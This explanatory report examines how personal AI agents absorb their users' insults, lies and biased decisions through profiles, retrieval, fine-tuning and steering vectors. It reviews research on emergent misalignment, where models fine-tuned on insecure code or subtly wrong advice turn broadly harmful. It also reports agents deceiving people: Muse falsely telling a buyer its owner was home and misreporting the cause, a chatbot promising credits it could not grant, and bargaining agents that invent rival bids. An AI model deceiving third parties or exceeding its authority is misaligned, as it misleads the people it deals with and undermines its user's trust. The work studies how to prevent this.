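# How personal AI agents pick up their users' misconduct, and how to keep it out

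## Personal agents and the records they learn from

A personal AI agent is an AI system that is adapted to one person and writes or acts on their behalf. Such agents answer email, arrange meetings, haggle over second-hand goods and sort applications. To do these things as the person would, they draw on what the person has already written and done, which reflects bad habits as well as good ones. An agent that copies this material faithfully may repeat an insult, a lie or an unfair refusal to people who have never dealt with the person.

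In a small early case, Ross Lazerowitz paid $83.20 to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 140,000 of his own messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. When he asked it for a 500-word blog post, it replied "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning", as the programmer Willison (2023) recounts on his blog. Putting off work is a mild vice in a person who then does it, but the model was going to do nothing in the morning, so the copied habit became a false promise. Lazerowitz was testing the model himself, and nobody else received the message. *The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits* (Pan, 2026), written for engineers, sketches a case in which customers receive the false messages. A company trains a chatbot on a year of support transcripts, and the chatbot then offers credits it has no authority to grant. It also copies the staff's statement that a case has been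 escalated, which was presumably true when they wrote it, but the chatbot is referring to a queue that does not exist for it.

In this report, the *user* is the person the agent acts for and learns from, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. A *third party* is anyone else the agent deals with, such as the recipient of an email, an applicant or the other side in a negotiation. The *record* is the past messages, decisions and demonstrations the agent learns from. *Style* is how the user expresses things, including length, formality, vocabulary and directness. *Misconduct* is conduct that wrongs a third party, here chiefly insult, discrimination and deception. Style and misconduct can appear in the same sentence. If a landlord writes very short replies that call people idiots, an agent that learns from her emails gets both the brevity and the insults.

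### What misconduct looks like in a record

Messages are the most familiar part of a record. A reader who knows nothing about the user can usually spot an insult from a single message, though an occasional joke between friends may mislead them. Lies are harder to find, because a reader can only tell whether "Two other people have offered the full rent" is true by checking whether those offers exist. Pan's escalation sentence was true in the record and became false when a machine repeated it, so checking the old messages for lies would not have caught it.

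Another kind of record is the user's past decisions, such as approvals, refusals, shortlists, grades and diagnoses. Each entry pairs a case with an outcome. A single entry can reveal discrimination if the user wrote down the reason, but often it shows only across many entries. A fair manager and a prejudiced one could both refuse an applicant with thin references. The difference appears when someone compares how similar applicants from different groups fared across a few hundred cases.

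A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the user's actions on a task, given to the agent as an example. Chess provides the cleanest demonstrations because a game record contains every move. Records of office work are patchier, made up of clicks, opened files and sent forms. Suppose a manager ticks "references checked" without opening the references. The tick is a lie only because an earlier step is missing, so the agent would have to notice the missing step to detect it. Or suppose she answers some applicants within the hour and never answers others. No single recording shows the unequal treatment, and the unanswered applicants may not appear in the recordings at all.

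### Four ways to personalize a model

Developers can make a general model behave like a particular person in several ways. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) groups these methods by whether the model learns during training, from examples it is given when it is used, or both. The distinction matters when someone has to remove misconduct the model has picked up, because examples given during use are easy to remove.

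A *written profile* is a description of the user that the system gives the model with each request. It might note that she signs with her initials and never offers a discount in a first reply. Users can write the profile themselves. The email program Superhuman, for example, lets them add details about their role and responsibilities, according to AI Central's *The Agentic Mailroom*. A model can also compile the profile from the record, in which case it may contain things the user never put into words. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents, built its test inboxes on this assumption. Each invented persona had ten emails, which did not necessarily name the persona's traits but held details from which an agent could infer them. Misconduct appears in a profile as an ordinary sentence, such as "short with tenants who complain", which anyone who opens the file can read and delete.

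With *retrieval*, the system gives the model examples instead of a description. It searches the record for items similar to the current task, puts them into the prompt, and asks the model for a new message in the same style. The investor Tunguz built such a tool. He presses a key and dictates his main points, the program finds earlier emails to and from the recipient, and a model writes the text in his tone. Searching by recipient is sensible, but if a user has been rude to one contractor for years, the search will retrieve those rude emails when that contractor next writes. For a contractor the user has always treated well, it will retrieve only civil emails, even if the archive contains a lot of abuse of other people.

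*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. The developer turns the record into pairs, each consisting of an incoming message x and the user's reply y, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the sum of −log p(y | x) over all pairs, which makes the user's actual replies more probable. Every reply is a target, whether it is insulting or courteous. Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to the model and detach later. Modal's *DoppelBot* describes how the cloud-computing company fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on the Slack messages of its chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, and deployed the result as a Slack bot. Deleting an offensive message after such training does not remove its influence, so the developer has to train again without it or counteract it in some other way.

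An *activation vector* changes a language model's internal state as the model writes. Each layer of the model turns text into a long list of numbers, its activations. A developer can run the model over passages in the user's style and over neutral passages with the same content, average the activations for each set, and subtract the neutral average from the other. The difference is the activation vector, v. During writing, the system replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength; a negative α pushes the text away from the style. The model's weights don't change, and α can differ from one email to the next. But if the user's tersest emails are often also her contemptuous ones, averaging them will probably put some of the contempt into a vector meant to capture terseness.

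Real systems mix these methods. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) takes as its model case an office assistant that monitors an inbox. After each event, the assistant stores a summary, some extracted facts, a useful sequence of actions or the verbatim text, depending on its design. It later retrieves what seems relevant to a new task. A rude exchange could therefore be stored as a quotation, a remark about a "difficult" client or a procedure for dealing with such clients, and the form may affect how strongly the user's conduct carries over to the agent.

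### Mimetic models

The ethical discussion of such systems largely starts from *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one person's data in some domain to predict and simulate that person's behavior in new situations. The model has to produce behavior and interact with others, not only predict what someone will do. The paper also distinguishes mimetic models from ordinary personalization, because they stand in for the user instead of adapting to the user, as a chatbot does when it remembers that its user likes short answers.

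Their framework has four roles: the target whom the model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it and the interactor who deals with it. With a personal agent, the target and operator are the same person, and the interactors are the third parties it deals with. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this framework but merges the creator with the operator and adds a spectator, who watches without taking part. Its examples of simulated individuals include chess players, Supreme Court justices whose decisions a model tries to predict, and users whose sent emails a model imitates when it drafts new ones.

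McIlroy-Young and colleagues anticipated much of this problem. They described a model that answers email in its user's style and so handles far more messages than the user could. They also imagined a teaching assistant's model that represents the assistant accurately and is rude to students, and asked whether the rudeness should reflect on the real person. They warned that a person's own biases "may be adopted or even amplified", and that deployment at scale would spread them. For example, someone prone to offensive comments could put copies of himself on several dating sites at once. They argued from scenarios and did not measure amplification. Only experiments can settle whether a model makes its user's faults worse or merely repeats them.

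McIlroy-Young and colleagues make two points that complicate easy remedies. First, such a model is usually judged by its fidelity, or how accurately it matches its target, so removing a rude person's rudeness makes the model worse by that measure. High fidelity also makes any lapse more serious, because people who have come to trust an accurate model will read an offensive output as the target's own. Second, some might see a model that is covertly more polite than its user as misleading the people who receive its messages. But the researchers also asked whether this is any more deceptive than following advice on how to write a politer email, which people have always done. That comparison seems convincing when the model only leaves out an insult, but less so when the recipient is trying to judge what the user is like to work with.

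### Agents in use

Personal agents that learn from their users' records were mostly hypothetical in 2022 and are now an ordinary product feature. At Google's developer conference in 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed Gmail replies that reproduced his usual greetings, his tone and his favorite adjective, "exciting", as The Decoder reported. In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that Gmail's "Help me write" could match the tone and style of a user's earlier emails and draw on context from Gmail and Drive. Superhuman drafts the reply before the user has opened the incoming message. According to figures from its co-founder, relayed by AI Central, users in the test period sent 40% of the drafts within a day, and 60% of those without any editing, so about one draft in four reached its recipient exactly as the model wrote it. The users still chose to send those drafts, but the figures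 don't measure how closely they read them.

Some people use agents but reject the replies they draft. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) lets Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet sort his inbox, but he turns down every reply they propose because he wants to know what goes out in his name and finds reviewing drafts tedious. Muse alone has been downloaded more than 10 million times since its launch in September 2026, according to *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, but the number of users is a poor guide to how many messages agents write.

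In workplaces, the third parties are often the user's own staff. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications. He first used it for drafts, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Employees can consult the agent before bringing a matter to Allaire. A double's manners can also be chosen by someone instead of learned from the record. Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, wanted a double to which employees could complain about budget cuts, and he designed it to be consistently agreeable and quick to apologize, as Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* describes.

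Not every wrong an agent commits comes from its user. Matt Robb, a Toronto video maker, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that when a buyer arrived while Robb was out, Muse sent the buyer the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Muse had also given out Robb's address, but he had unknowingly permitted that by ticking "allow always", according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reproduces the message in which Muse told Robb of the failed pickup and attributed the false message to an automatic reply that claimed he was home without any way to verify it. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. Still, nothing in the reporting suggests that Robb had a habit of telling buyers he was home when he was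 not, and cleaning his old messages would not have prevented this false one.

### An invented example: the lettings manager

Real records of this kind are private, and few include a count of the misconduct in them, so the following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A lettings manager, who rents out flats for their owners, wants an agent to write her emails and help her choose among rental applicants. Her record contains 2,000 sent emails and 500 past decisions on applicants. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which differ in a trait that should not affect the choice, such as ethnic origin. Each email falls under at most one heading.

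| Part of the record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that insult the recipient | 60 of 2,000 | 3% |
| Emails that state something false to gain an advantage | 40 of 2,000 | 2% |
| Emails that are blunt but wrong nobody | 200 of 2,000 | 10% |
| All other emails | 1,700 of 2,000 | 85% |
| Approved applicants in group A | 180 of 300 | 60% |
| Approved applicants in group B | 80 of 200 | 40% |

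Misconduct appears in 100 of her emails, or 5%. Sixty are insulting and 40 contain false statements. Another 200 are blunt, which is part of the style she wants the agent to learn. A careful reader could pick out the insults from the emails alone, but would need her files to identify the false statements, because the files show which flats had other offers and which repairs the owner had approved.

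None of her decisions contains an offensive sentence. Only the totals show that group B's approval rate is 20 percentage points below group A's, or two-thirds as high. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups might differ in income or references. But an agent that learned to imitate her decisions would probably reproduce the gap among similar applicants, whatever its cause.

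## How a user's conduct reaches the agent, and how much of it does

The lettings manager insults the recipient in 3% of her emails. Her agent might insult recipients at the same rate, more often or hardly ever. The rate depends largely on how her record reaches the model, because a profile, a search through old emails and a round of training each pass on different parts of it.

### Profiles and searches

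A written profile describes a user's behavior to the model, usually without including how often it happens. Someone who reads all 2,000 emails learns that the manager is mostly civil and sometimes loses her temper with tenants. A profile that condenses this to "short with tenants who complain" gives the model a description to apply to every complaint.

Habits that nobody wrote down mostly stay out of a profile, although the model may fill the gaps with guesses. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind and elsewhere had a chatbot interview more than 1,000 people and built an agent from each interview. When the people and their agents took a long-running survey of American opinion, their answers were 85% identical on average. The reporter was interviewed for nearly two hours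 and found that his agent did not speak like him. When he asked it for an embarrassing memory, it invented a fall onto a table of snacks at a college party. An agent of this kind may leave out its user's insults but still tell third parties something false.

Retrieval copies conduct more directly, because it puts the user's own words in the model's prompt. The system converts the incoming email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then picks the few stored emails whose embeddings are closest, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. An angry complaint about a broken boiler will probably be closest to earlier angry complaints, which are the emails most likely to have provoked the manager.

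Suppose 100 of her emails are replies to angry tenants, and 40 of her 60 insults are among them. If the system picked four of the 2,000 emails at random, the chance of at least one insult would be about 11%. If it picked four of the 100 replies to angry tenants, the chance would be about 88%. The search alone raises the expected share of insults among the examples from 3% to 40%.

### Agents that repeat their past actions

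Researchers have studied how closely models follow such examples, using agents that store their own completed tasks and look up similar ones later. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. It held for GPT-4o-mini, which they used for most of the work, and for the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

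Following past examples helps only if the examples are good. The researchers gave each agent 100 or 180 examples to start with, then varied what it added to them over 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
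| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. The driving agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing, and filtering by a language model did not fully fix this. To check that stored mistakes were the cause, the researchers replaced the agent's own path in the retrieved examples with the correct one. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent stored everything, the gap between corrected and uncorrected examples grew over time. When the researchers added noise to the initial examples, performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks even though the agent stored nothing new. A personal agent starts in much the same position because its user's faults are already in its memory.

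An agent copying a wrong turn is weak evidence that it would copy an insult, though. Developers train language models not to abuse people, and that training may lead a model to soften an abusive example even if it would copy a bad driving path. The experiments show that agents follow similar examples closely, but they don't measure how often agents copy misconduct.

An email agent also adds to its own record. When the user sends a draft the agent wrote, it goes into the sent folder, where the agent's later searches can find it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake can survive deletion in a system like this. An agent draws a faulty rule from past tasks, acts on it and stores what it did. Someone deletes the rule, but the agent later summarizes the stored actions and arrives at the same rule again. For the manager's agent, the rule might be that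 tenants who report damp are exaggerating, and the stored actions would be dismissive replies. The paper reports an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

They also found that keeping rules alongside records can make an agent less successful at its tasks. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, an agent that kept both succeeded at 33.3% of simulated household tasks, while one that kept only records succeeded at 41.6%. With Google's Gemma 4, keeping both helped on two of the three sets of tasks, so the effect depends on the model and the tasks.

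A good outcome also doesn't show that an old action is worth repeating. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, concludes from earlier work that neither similarity nor past success guarantees that a memory will help with the present task. Past success is an especially bad guide in correspondence. If an insulting reply made a tenant stop writing, a memory system that scores results only by how well they served the user would rate that reply highly.

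### What fine-tuning absorbs

Fine-tuning teaches the model how probable each kind of reply is in each kind of situation, rather than giving it a particular email to copy. In this record, 40 of the 100 replies to angry tenants are insulting. If the model assigns probability q to an insulting reply, these 100 replies add −40 log q − 60 log(1 − q) to the training loss, a term that is smallest at q = 0.4. Training therefore pushes the model toward the user's own rate of insults in each situation the model can distinguish, which here is 40% with angry tenants and about 1% with everyone else.

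The agent's messages also depend on how the system picks words from the model's probabilities. Developers often set it to favor the most likely continuation. Under the strictest setting, an insult with a probability of 40% might never appear, while one with a probability of 60% might appear every time. The real process is messier because the model chooses word by word, but an agent could still exaggerate or suppress a habit in this way, even if it had learned the habit accurately.

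The model may also learn the habit inaccurately, because sixty insults are few examples from which to work out when an insult occurs. It may associate contempt with brevity, for example, and become contemptuous whenever it has reason to be brief. An agent can also inherit a bias from past decisions.

Fine-tuning can weaken the model's own restraint as well, even when the training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general questions with innocuous human-written answers. When given 440 unsafe requests, every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original had. The amount varied by chance. Two versions of Llama that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

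When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its tendency to obey bad requests increased far less. They infer that most of the damage comes from training on material that is new to the model. A user's emails are human writing, so training an agent on them is closer to the condition that did more damage. But the benchmark measures whether a model obeys bad requests, whereas an email agent mostly has to avoid being rude unprompted. On the requests for hate speech, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average after training on one of the datasets, while Llama's changed much less.

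### Emergent misalignment

A few deceptive examples may also change more than the habit they show. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior that results from fine-tuning, does not come from a loss of ability, and appears when both the prompt and the content of the response are outside the training domain. By this definition, an agent that learns to invent rival offers for a flat is only copying. If it also began to give tenants dangerous advice about gas heaters, that would be emergent misalignment.

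In the first demonstration, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) then got the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each domain, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which matters here because the lies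 in a person's email are usually plausible.

These OpenAI researchers also compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a direction in that activity they named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the behavior. One interpretation is that the model infers from bad examples what sort of character is speaking, and then plays that character elsewhere.

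The result is also relevant to activation vectors. If v is the manager's style vector and t is a unit vector in a toxic direction, adding αv moves the model's state by α(v·t) along t. Changing the style therefore also changes the toxicity, unless v and t are perpendicular. Because the system can apply the style vector to every email, contempt that the manager showed only to angry tenants could appear in replies to people she has always treated well.

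Most records contain far more good conduct than bad, so it matters how much effect a small share of bad conduct has. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of bad and harmless examples, then tested them on both ordinary questions and questions that resembled the bad examples. In one dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and no other recipe did, and the related questions mentioned fish or the sea. Another dataset combined insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, and the related questions asked the model to format its answer as Python code.

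| Model and bad examples | Share of training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers in a related context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | 20% | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

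Diluting the insecure code with other data stopped the misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but many remained in contexts related to the insecure code. For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers in the related context by less than three percentage points. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers there. The manager's 60 insults and 40 false statements also make up 5% of her 2,000 emails, though the percentage is the only similarity. If her agent behaved like these models, it could write unobjectionable emails about viewing times but seriously misbehave when replying to an angry tenant.

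Other results suggest that the effect is easier to reverse. Miles Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it with 200 harmless examples in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B returned to normal within about 40 examples, though it could be misaligned again. But Dubiński and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 harmless examples and still found misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue from the bad data. A quick recovery on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is gone.

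The number of bad examples is not enough to predict their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by five percentage points or raised it by ten, depending on which ones were removed. The researchers chose those examples for their influence, so a haphazard cleanup would probably have neither effect. The rates also depend on which model judges the answers and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out.

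None of these experiments used ordinary people's emails. The bad recipes and advice were synthetic, and whole datasets or large blocks of them taught a single fault. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also tried natural, human-written data, which is closer to a personal record, and got the weakest result. Broad misalignment appeared only if training had left the model slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. Developers also have training methods that can block a trait. Emergent misalignment is worth checking for after fine-tuning on a record with a few lies in it, but the evidence does not show that it is likely.

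### Owners and their agents on Moltbook

Laboratory studies can show that an agent can pick up its user's conduct, but not how much of that conduct it picks up in daily use. To investigate this, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 working agents to their owners. The agents posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, with people as spectators. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that can give a model access to its owner's files, chats and tools, so an agent might have handled its owner's everyday tasks before it first posted.

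Each agent had a public link to its owner's Twitter account. The researchers collected up to ten recent tweets per owner and compared 69,559 tweets with 44,588 agent posts on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. For each feature, they ranked the owners and the agents and computed Spearman's correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. After a correction for testing 43 features at once, 37 of the correlations were statistically significant. The median across all 43 was 0.067. Selected correlations follow, with separate figures for agents that had no public description, or bio.

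| Feature | ρ, all pairs | ρ, agents without a bio |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capital letters | 0.174 | 0.172 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| Average length of a post | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| Formality | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| Anger words | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Joy words | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These relationships are weak. The owners' ranks account for about 2% of the variation in the agents' ranks for negative sentiment and 0.1% for anger words (the square of ρ). The true relationships may be stronger, since ten tweets are a noisy measure of a person and the two platforms differ. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that one person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15. By that standard, several features of style carry over from owner to agent about as well as they carry over between platforms for the same person.

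Owners and agents might resemble each other simply because both groups talk about cryptocurrency and AI. To test this, the researchers reassigned agents to owners at random 10,000 times and recomputed the correlations. Shuffling breaks the link between each owner and their agent, so any similarity that remains comes from what the two groups have in common. All 37 correlations exceeded the shuffled values. In a stricter version, the researchers swapped agents only between owner-agent pairs that mentioned the same combination of six topics. Of the 30 significant features that did not concern topics, 28 remained significant.

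Another possible explanation is that owners told their agents how to behave. Among the roughly half of agents that had no bio, 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant, and the median was 0.074, so instructions visible in a bio are unlikely to explain the resemblance. But OpenClaw also reads private configuration files, which the researchers could not see, and an owner may have described a whole personality there. Luo and colleagues think that agents mostly absorb their owners' ways through repeated use. They consider this the best explanation but don't claim to have proved it.

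The researchers scored each pair separately for resemblance in topics, values, emotion and style. Pairs that were alike in style also tended to be alike in emotion, with a correlation of 0.224, the highest among the six combinations. The correlation is still weak enough that an agent could often have one resemblance without the other, which matters for anyone who hopes to copy style alone.

The agents were also much milder than their owners. Per 1,000 words, they used 0.50 anger words to the owners' 1.41, and 3.32 joy words to the owners' 0.99. Luo and colleagues relate this difference to the positive tone that language models commonly adopt. Angrier owners still tended to have very slightly angrier agents, so the base model seems to dampen anger while personalization passes some of it on. Part of the difference could also come from the setting, since people argue with each other on Twitter,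 whereas these agents were writing for other agents.

The study did not measure insults, deception or discrimination. Its measures count words, so they score a post lamenting a market crash as negative even though it harms nobody, and they miss a polite lie about a rival offer. The study also covers only Moltbook's first week, when the agents posting belonged to early enthusiasts.

The paper is also inconsistent about when the owners' tweets were written. According to the introduction, they all predate the agents, which would rule out any influence of agents on owners. But according to the data description, the researchers took each owner's latest tweets as of February 7, 2026, whether or not they came before the agent, so some owners may have been tweeting about what their agents had just done. Some owners may also have written their agents' posts themselves, although 32 of the 37 correlations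 held when the researchers dropped the 20% of agents whose posting times looked most suspicious.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. It followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and compared the meaning of each post and comment with the agent's description of itself. The similarity threshold was set so that only 5% of random pairings would pass. Of the real pairings, 5.83% of posts passed, barely more than chance, and 11.03% of comments did. Average similarity fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh.

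The two findings are compatible, because an agent's declared persona is not the same as its owner. An agent whose description says that it helps with Android apps can post about philosophy and still write in its owner's clipped lower case. Templates for minting a digital token made up 57.2% of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data, which may have lowered the match between personas and posts. Even so, their result suggests that a profile can't be relied on to keep an agent's behavior the same, whether good or bad, once other agents and upvotes start to influence it. They also found much less personal conflict than in human communities. The agents tended to withdraw from hostility, although an early quarrel in a thread made later ones more likely.

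### Instructions without a record

Users can pass on their habits even to an agent that has learned nothing from their past. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write one set of instructions for an AI agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. If negotiations failed, the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000 and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, so a deal split $4,000 between them and no deal gave both nothing. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions. Their bonus was the average of their two agents' gains, divided by 1,000.

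The participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical representation of their instructions explained 63%. Everyone had the same goal, so personal tastes should have made no difference, and with neutral agents the outcomes would have varied only through the randomness of the language model. The agents never received the participants' gender or personality scores, so these traits must have affected the outcomes through what people wrote. Using better models made little difference.

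In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people also negotiated with each other under the same rules. According to the abstract, outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did, and the effects of gender and personality were sometimes reversed. An agent's conduct can thus depend on its user without resembling the user's conduct. Someone who is timid in person may write fierce instructions, or may be bad at writing instructions, and either would appear in the results as a personal difference.

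Driving a hard bargain over price isn't misconduct, since it wrongs nobody. The experiment still matters here because it involved no record, so cleaning the record could not have changed the result. Some users would even choose bad conduct on purpose. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes an experiment in which participants could pick cheating data to train a machine.

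### How much misconduct carries over

To measure how much misconduct carries over, researchers would need three rates of misconduct in replies to the same incoming messages: the user's rate u, the personal agent's rate a, and the rate b of the same model before personalization. The share that carries over is (a − b)/(u − b). A value of 0 would mean that personalization added no misconduct, 1 would mean that the agent misbehaved as often as the user, and anything above 1 would mean that it misbehaved more often. Suppose that the lettings manager insults 3% of recipients, the model before personalization insults 0.1%, and her agent insults 1%. The share is then 0.9/2.9, or about 31%.

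The studies above did not measure how much of a user's misconduct reaches the agent. Luo and colleagues compared owners with agents that were on different platforms and had different audiences, and they had no unpersonalized agents for comparison. Xiong and colleagues closely measured the copying of technical mistakes, but not of misconduct. The work on emergent misalignment compares models before and after training, but those models had no user whose habits they were supposed to learn.

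The transfer of general tone in everyday use looks real but small, and the transfer of anger is barely detectable. These studies give no figure for insults, lies or discrimination. The Moltbook averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases, because they pool all of an agent's posts, while retrieval and fine-tuning both concentrate bad conduct in the situations that provoked it before. An agent could be milder than the manager across 2,000 emails and still insult a large share of the 100 angry tenants, so her overall rate of 3% doesn't predict or limit how often it would insult them.

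## Deciding which habits an agent may copy

Suppose the developer of the lettings manager's agent could set how often it insults tenants, how often it lies and how blunt it is. The developer could not take the right settings from the manager's record, which shows what she did rather than what she wants an agent to do for her.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent's authority rests on what the principal indicates she wants done. Written instructions may not cover all of that authority, so an agent also has to read other signs, including habits. If the manager has signed 2,000 emails with her initials, an agent can reasonably treat that as her wish. Her 60 insults are much weaker evidence of what she wants. She may have been tired, or counted on phoning the tenant to apologize. She may not know she has the habit. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan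 and colleagues, 2023) recounts that when Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its past decisions, the algorithm revealed a gender bias that had gone unnoticed in the individual decisions.

A rough formula separates the user's wishes from the harm to others. Let p be the probability that the user wants a habit copied, b the benefit to her if she does, c the loss to her if she doesn't, and h the harm to the third party. Copying the habit is then worth pb − (1 − p)c − h. For a signature, h is zero, so copying makes sense once p exceeds c/(b + c). That threshold is low because a wrong guess requires only a small correction from her. For an insult, h is positive whether or not she wanted it sent. Even if the agent were certain she did, copying would be worth b − h, which could be negative, so asking her what she wants can't fully settle what the agent may do.

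Four views of what an agent may copy differ in how they handle this sum. Under the first, the law determines h. Under the second, certain harms are forbidden, however large b is. The third is mostly about how to estimate p. Under the fourth, b excludes any benefit that consists in someone else's suffering.

### Doing what the user would do

On the simplest view, a faithful agent does anything legal that its user would do. The best argument for this starts from the user's freedom. The manager may write a curt letter or tell a contractor exactly what she thinks of his work without anyone's approval, and it isn't obvious why she should lose that freedom by using an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who acts through an authorized agent is exercising an entitlement she already has in a different way. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly describes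 an automated proxy as a way to exercise rights the user already holds. Both papers are about access to websites and platforms, but the reasoning extends to letters, so a software company that rewrites the manager's correspondence to suit its own taste takes away some of her freedom.

The duty of loyalty requires an agent to benefit its user, not to resemble her. Since no principal can spell out every desire, the agent has to act for her benefit without waiting for instructions. An agent that softened all her demands might cost her money, but an insult that sends a tenant to a lawyer doesn't benefit her either.

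The user also has restraints that the agent lacks. A cruel email takes her ten minutes to write, and she may change her mind after five. An agent finishes the same email in seconds, so what she does herself is a poor guide to what she would do if it took no effort. Much ordinary nastiness is legal, so an agent that refused only to break the law could still copy many of her insults and some of her lies.

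A test that defines faithfulness narrowly can pass an agent that lies, even when the test's designers care about honesty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, draws five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to the limits of the agent's authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. It defines candor as making no false factual claims for the user. But an agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the correct outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A separate candor score records whether the agent misreported an offer to its own user. By these definitions, an agent that told the other side about an invented rival bidder could still count as a faithful success.

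### Staying within the user's own duties

A person can't give her agent a permission she doesn't have. The manager isn't allowed to falsely tell an applicant that someone else has offered the full rent, so she can't authorize her agent to do it. *The Agentic Web* accepts this limit too, since its case for delegation covers only agents that respect the limits their users face.

This view accounts for third parties, who have agreed to nothing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but rarely found any notice to those people or a way for them to challenge what the agent had done. It notes that the person who grants permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. The manager can accept risks to her own money and reputation, but she can't consent on an applicant's behalf to that applicant being lied to.

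An agent may sometimes also have to avoid things its user is allowed to do. A friend who lets the manager call him an idiot might not extend that permission to software that writes while she is asleep. Apologies and condolences raise a similar difficulty, because part of their value is that the sender took the trouble to write them.

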